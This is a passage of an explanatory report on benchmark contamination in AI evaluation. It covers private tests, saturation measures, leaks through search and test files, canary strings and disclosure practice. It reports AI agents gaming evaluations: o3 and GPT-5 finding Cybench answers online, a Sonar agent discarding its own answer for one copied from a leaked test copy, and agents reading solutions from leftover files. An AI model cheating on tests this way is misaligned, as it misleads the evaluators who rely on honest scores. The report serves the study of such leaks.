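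The estimate could be too low, because the detailed reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It also applies only to the public tasks. Scale AI derived the start-up tasks from the history of code changes in the same way, so they may well have the same faults, but outsiders can't inspect them.

OpenAI doesn't explain how a model could pass 80% of the tasks if 30% are broken. Such a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little may explain most of this, since the engineers found that fault in 9.4% of the tasks. But a model that remembers the official solution can also pass an unfair test, as with `edit_only`, and the 731 tasks come from public code. The audit didn't check for memorised answers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

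### Why a lower private score doesn't measure contamination

A model can score higher on a test's public part than on its private part without remembering any of the tasks, if more of the private tasks are broken. Suppose such a model solves 80% of sound tasks and fails every broken one. If 10% of the public tasks and 30% of the private tasks are broken, it scores 72% on the public part and 56% on the private part.

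Difficulty can have the same effect. A start-up's code may be hard to work with because it has few comments, follows unusual conventions or was written in a hurry, while a popular public project has been read and corrected by strangers for years. These differences make private code a realistic test for a company whose own code is messy, but the gap can't be used to measure contamination unless the evaluator corrects for them.

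It is just as easy to miss contamination that is there. If memorization adds 10 points to the public score and the private tasks happen to be 10 points easier, the two scores will match.

An evaluator can deal with broken tasks by auditing both parts in the same way and comparing only the sound tasks. Correcting for differences in difficulty is harder. The usual method needs a model whose training ended before the public code appeared, and for long-running public projects any such model would probably be too weak to solve many tasks. Skilled programmers who know neither the public nor the private projects could replace the model, but hiring them would be expensive. If the evaluator has enough unpublished tasks, the cleanest solution is to divide them at random, publish half, and check whether later models do better on that half.

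### The case against private tests

The main complaint about private tests is that outsiders can't check them. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found the faults by reading the tasks, running the tests and studying the official solutions. An outsider who sees only a score for the start-up projects can do none of this. Private tests can therefore solve the contamination problem while hiding other problems that are at least as large.

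Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, add that the companies running these tests may have conflicts of interest. Their main example is Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests and also sells training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere. Such a company could design a test that suits its clients. Even if it acts in good faith, experts who write training examples for one model may later judge several models' answers, and they will tend to prefer answers written the way they would write them.

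Bansal and Maini simulated this second problem with language models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies respond to 805 new prompts. GPT-4o and Claude judged which response was better.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
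|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

When Bansal and Maini converted these preferences into chess-style ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points behind with Claude. The experiment can't establish how much of this difference is bias, since nobody knows which copy was better. Human experts may also be less partial than language models, which earlier research found to recognise and favour their own text. Bansal and Maini note that they don't see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

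The problem is also much smaller when a test has fixed answers. An expert's taste has little influence on whether a program passes its tests or whether alarm code 4 means blocked tubing, though the curator still decides which tasks to include.

Public tests can involve conflicts of interest too. Tencent helped to create CL-bench, and its own model HY 2.0 was among the ten tested, so Dou and colleagues had to explain that they finalised the data after that model's release. But unlike with a private test, anyone who doubts CL-bench can download the tasks and check them. Bansal and Maini want private evaluators to declare their financial ties to developers, and want different people to supply training data and run the tests. A partly public test such as SWE-bench Pro is another compromise, because outsiders can inspect the public tasks to get some idea of the quality of the hidden ones. An independent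 reviewer could also inspect the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether private tests last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that private tests of language models were about as saturated as public ones, although people often defend private tests on the grounds that they stay useful for longer. They call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Of the 60 tests they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. They conclude that evaluators shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

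Only four of the 60 tests were private, far too few to show that privacy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private tests in general would run from about 7% to 93%.

The measure itself also needs care. Akhtar and colleagues take the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of test items $n$, and calculate

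$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the top five scores are too close together to tell apart. The error is calculated by dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the standard $n$ so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results, but this makes every test look less precise than it is.

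The choice of error formula greatly changes how saturated CL-bench appears. At launch, the best model scored 23.7% and the fifth-best 17.6% on its 1,899 tasks. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives an error of 8.6 points and a saturation of 0.61, which they would class as moderate, although the best model failed about three-quarters of the tasks. The standard formula gives an error of 1.3 points and a saturation of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the standard formula to all 60 tests, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

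In their combined analysis, a test's age and its number of items had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size is partly built in, because the formula includes the number of items, $n$. The link with age is modest. 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the age trend on its own wasn't statistically significant.

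Saturation also differs from contamination. A private test can saturate because all the leading models have become good at the task, in which case the test has worked as intended. If only one developer trained on a public test, that developer's model may score well above the others, leaving the test badly contaminated but not saturated. Even a much larger study of saturation therefore wouldn't show whether private tests prevent recall.

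Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly and rotating hidden subsets, which would also help against contamination. Refreshing tests with expert-written material would take a lot of expert time. At CL-bench's rate of 20 hours per context, replacing 100 contexts a year would take about 2,000 hours, or one expert working full time.

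## Leaks during testing, and what evaluators disclose

The answers to a task can leak during the test even if the task is newer than the model. Many models now work as agents, which can search the web, open files and run commands before they answer. An agent may find a copy of the test online or, even without web search, find the answers in the files the evaluator gave it.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent's copy of a software project may include the project's later history, which contains the official fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also warns about leftover solution files, and once found an answer in a security test's configuration file.

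In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's logs for attempts that succeeded because of leaked solutions. They found such attempts in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a security test, and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding answers online. These were among the newer and more capable models tested, so current agents may do this more often.

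### How often search agents find the answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three public tests. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets.

| Questions contaminated | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
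|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, then found a different answer in a copy of the test and switched to it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10% higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20% higher. The contaminated questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence because it compares accuracy on the same questions with and without access to Hugging Face. The second test also revealed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that did not appear in the first comparison.

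Leaked answers raised overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam only slightly, by about half a point if the 15% means percentage points. A difference that small matters only when two models are nearly tied. But the method detected only Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name, so it would have missed a copy on a forum or blog.

To look for other leaks, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Some of the excluded pages may have held useful information but no test answers, and the filter doesn't work reliably on pages without a recorded date.

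In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether the pages an agent opened, on any site, contained the answer. They ran most of their experiments with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests. The agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, but only 1% of those in the more recent MedXpertQA.

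They report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure looks too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of these questions, which could add at most 2 points. MedMCQA gives a firmer estimate. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the rest. If it had done no better on the leaked questions than on the rest, its overall score would have been about 85% instead of 87%.

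A high leak rate can come with only a small gain. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, an American medical exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have helped much. The model may already have learned the answers in training.

### Looking up the manual

A technician with a faulty pump would open the manual but would have no answer key. A test of how well an assistant does the technician's job should therefore allow the manual but not the answer key. In a closed-book test, access to either would spoil the result.

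CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists consulting documentation among the legitimate uses of the internet in security tests. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, but in its security tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. For the pump, an evaluator could put an offline copy of the manual in the test environment, so the agent has the right edition without access to the rest of the web.

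Some cases are harder to classify. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that seems to search selected sources such as medical journals, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from journal articles, Wang and colleagues put its leak rate at 78%. Finding the right article is a success if PubMedQA is meant to test search, but if the agent is supposed to draw the conclusion from the data, an article that states the conclusion gives the answer away. The same question applies to a forum thread about the pump's alarm code 4.

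Evaluators therefore need to tell the agent what it may look up. CAISI found that some of its instructions were too strict. It had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. An agent that obeyed could score lower than one that ignored the rule. CAISI recommends checking the logs for violations with the help of other models, and discarding attempts that break the rules or counting them as failures.

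### How test material gets out afterwards

A test that was clean for one model may be contaminated for the next, because running the test and reporting the results can expose its contents. Researchers often publish their questions so that others can check the results, and they may also publish logs that quote the questions. Han and colleagues warn that shared logs can spread test data, but they released their own complete logs so that others could audit their findings.

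Testing also exposes unpublished material, because evaluators have to send every question to a model's provider unless they run the model on their own computers. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. A provider may never train on the items it receives.

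Open-book tests expose more, because the prompt includes the documentation as well as the question. A manufacturer that tests a model on an unpublished pump manual sends the provider the whole manual. If the provider trains on it, a later model may have memorized its contents.

### Canary strings, encryption and contracts

A canary string is a long, unique code that test authors put in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. This works only if the string stays in every copy and developers filter for it. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed.

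The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced canary strings. Their training data must have included text containing a string, but that text could have been an article about a test rather than the test itself. Google filters out text that contains test questions but doesn't filter for canary strings. This can catch copies of a test that lack the string, but may miss a discussion that gives away an answer without quoting the question. Developers could easily filter for both test questions and canary strings.

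Canary strings are also a poor fit for product documentation. A manufacturer could put one in its manual, but most manufacturers want models to know their products.

Encrypting the files before release stops crawlers from collecting readable questions by accident, while anyone with the password can still run the test. The protection ends once someone posts a decrypted copy. Restricting downloads has the same weakness. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict downloads, but the leaks Han and colleagues found came from unrestricted copies that other people had uploaded.

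Neither measure protects the questions in a prompt, because the model has to read them. To protect the questions, an evaluator can ask the provider to agree by contract not to train on the prompts and to delete them after a fixed period. The evaluator needs both promises, since a provider could train on prompts before deleting them. Outsiders usually can't check whether the provider keeps these promises, and the contract doesn't bind a separate search company that receives the agent's queries. Running a downloadable model offline is the safest option, but this isn't possible with most leading models.

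### Test data that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose releasing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Their idea relies on a difference between training a model and using it. In training, the model has to process the actual text of a question. When it answers, it can work from numbers it has already calculated from that text. For a question $t$ tokens long and a model with $L$ layers, they would release

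$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\,V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the stored numbers (keys and values) for every token and layer, $h_t^{(L-1)}$ is the last token's state just before the final layer, and $Y$ is the correct answer in plain text. The question itself stays secret.

This would probably stop accidental contamination, since developers who collect web text have no reason to collect these numbers. It's less likely to stop someone who wants the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover text from the stored numbers, though these work much less well on many newer models. A simpler attack would be to load the numbers into the model and ask it to repeat the question. This may work, since the model can already use the numbers to answer the question.

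The numbers also work only with the model that produced them. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest translating them for other models, citing research in which parts of different models worked together after a simple conversion. But they have not tested this proposal, and the translation could introduce errors that look like a lack of ability. An evaluator would also need access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't normally give.

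Storage is a smaller problem. With the older model Llama 2 7B, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 50 GB, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 MB. The method doesn't suit most tests of agents, because the agent's actions change what it reads next. It also can't prevent derivative contamination.

### Five types of contamination and their remedies

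Official advice also focuses on protecting the questions. *Best Practice* (2026), written for independent evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping questions or answers private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends withholding a large part of the test and comparing scores on the public and hidden parts.

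In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues argued that this advice addresses only one of five types of contamination. They order the types so that the main remedy for each one does not prevent the next. The pump examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | Remedy that fails | Remedies that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the test question about code 4 | None listed | Keeping the questions private |
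| Derivative | The training data include the manual | Keeping the questions private | Checking when the sources became public; questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | A question asks which part will prove faulty, and the training data include the later recall notice | Checking the sources, which are older than the recall | Questions whose outcome was still unknown at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The training data include hundreds of similar troubleshooting questions | Writing questions on newer material | Altering the questions and comparing scores |
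| Acquired | An agent finds the answer during the test | Every remedy aimed at training data | Limiting access, cleaning the files and reading the logs |

Keeping the test private leaves the manual, the recall notice and similar questions about other pumps in the training data. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding an answer in a file. Angulo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that holding out a test set prevents only direct contamination. Secrecy also helps against acquired contamination, because an agent can't find an answer key online if nobody has posted it, but it doesn't fully prevent it, since the agent may find the answer elsewhere.

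Acquired contamination also shifts responsibility for reporting from a test's developers to its evaluators. Developers can check the sources of their questions once, but they can't know whether a later evaluator will leave web search on. Angulo and colleagues therefore want the disclosure to accompany each published score. They don't accept telling the model not to look for answers as a control, because it works only if the model obeys.

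### What 38 documents disclosed

Angulo and colleagues checked how much evaluators already disclose in 38 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 19 papers introducing tests and 7 reports by independent evaluators. Two people who had not helped design the study read each document and looked for information about the first capability score it reported.

| Type of contamination | Fully reported | Mentioned at all |
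|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% |

The figures for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents in which the model could access something outside its weights during the test. No document addressed all five types.

For derivative contamination, the readers looked for any sign that the evaluator had considered whether the test's sources were public and might have been in the training data. No document reported this fully. Four documents (11%) mentioned it, all of them papers introducing tests.

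The audit may make developers look less careful than they are. A system card can cover dozens of tests, and the readers counted only checks that applied to the first. The sample is also small, and half of the documents come from just seven organisations.

The two readers often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured the readers' agreement on 29 documents with weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items the readers looked for. When one reader coded five documents a second time, the kappa between the two codings was 0.84.

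For derivative contamination, kappa was 0.00 even though the readers gave the same code 79% of the time. Nearly every code was "absent", so two people would often agree by chance. The readers could recognise when a document didn't mention the sources, but the audit can't show whether they would agree on what counts as a full report. The finding that no document fully reported derivative contamination holds whichever reader was right.

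The figures for the acquired type are much less certain. The readers gave the same code only 55% of the time, and more than half of the disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether this type applied to the test at all. One of the researchers settled the disputed codes, but other ways of settling them could put the share of full reports anywhere from 0% to 45%.

### A disclosure record for the pump

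Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form has four parts: scores for different groups of questions, the effort made to get the model's best performance, the controls for each type of contamination, and whether others can generate new versions of the test. An evaluator can mark a type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator who marks "unknown" should explain whether nobody outside the developer could check, the evaluator didn't check, or the information is confidential.

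This record adapts the form to the invented pump and adds the publication dates and the closed-book score. In October 2026, the evaluator tested Model A on 100 questions about the redesigned pump. The questions covered only facts that the search did not find in any source earlier than the new manual.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claimed ability | Answering questions about a new pump from its manual |
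| Earliest public date found | September 2026, when the manufacturer published the manual |
| Model's stated cutoff | January 2026 (released May 2026) |
| Open-book score | 55% (95% confidence interval 45% to 64%) |
| Closed-book score | 6% (3% to 12%) |
| Scores by group | Not calculated |
| Effort | One attempt per question, with no tools |
| Network access | None for the model; search switched off |
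| Direct contamination | Controlled: the evaluator wrote the questions after the model's release |
| Derivative contamination | Controlled, unless the search missed an earlier source |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: no question asks for a prediction |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: the evaluator didn't test altered questions |
| Acquired contamination | Not applicable: the model received only the question and the manual |
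| New versions of the test | No published method for generating them |
| Exposure through testing | The provider received all the questions and the manual, and agreed not to train on them |
| Still unknown | Whether a draft of the manual was public before the model's release (the search can't rule it out); whether the provider kept the prompts (the evaluator can't check); how many wrong answers came from memory of the old pump (not assessed) |

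The low closed-book score is consistent with the dates, since a model that had learned the new alarm codes would probably have got more of them right. The record applies only to Model A. For a model with a cutoff in 2027, the evaluator would have to mark derivative contamination as "not controlled", because the manual is now public, and direct contamination as "unknown", because the provider has had the questions since October 2026.
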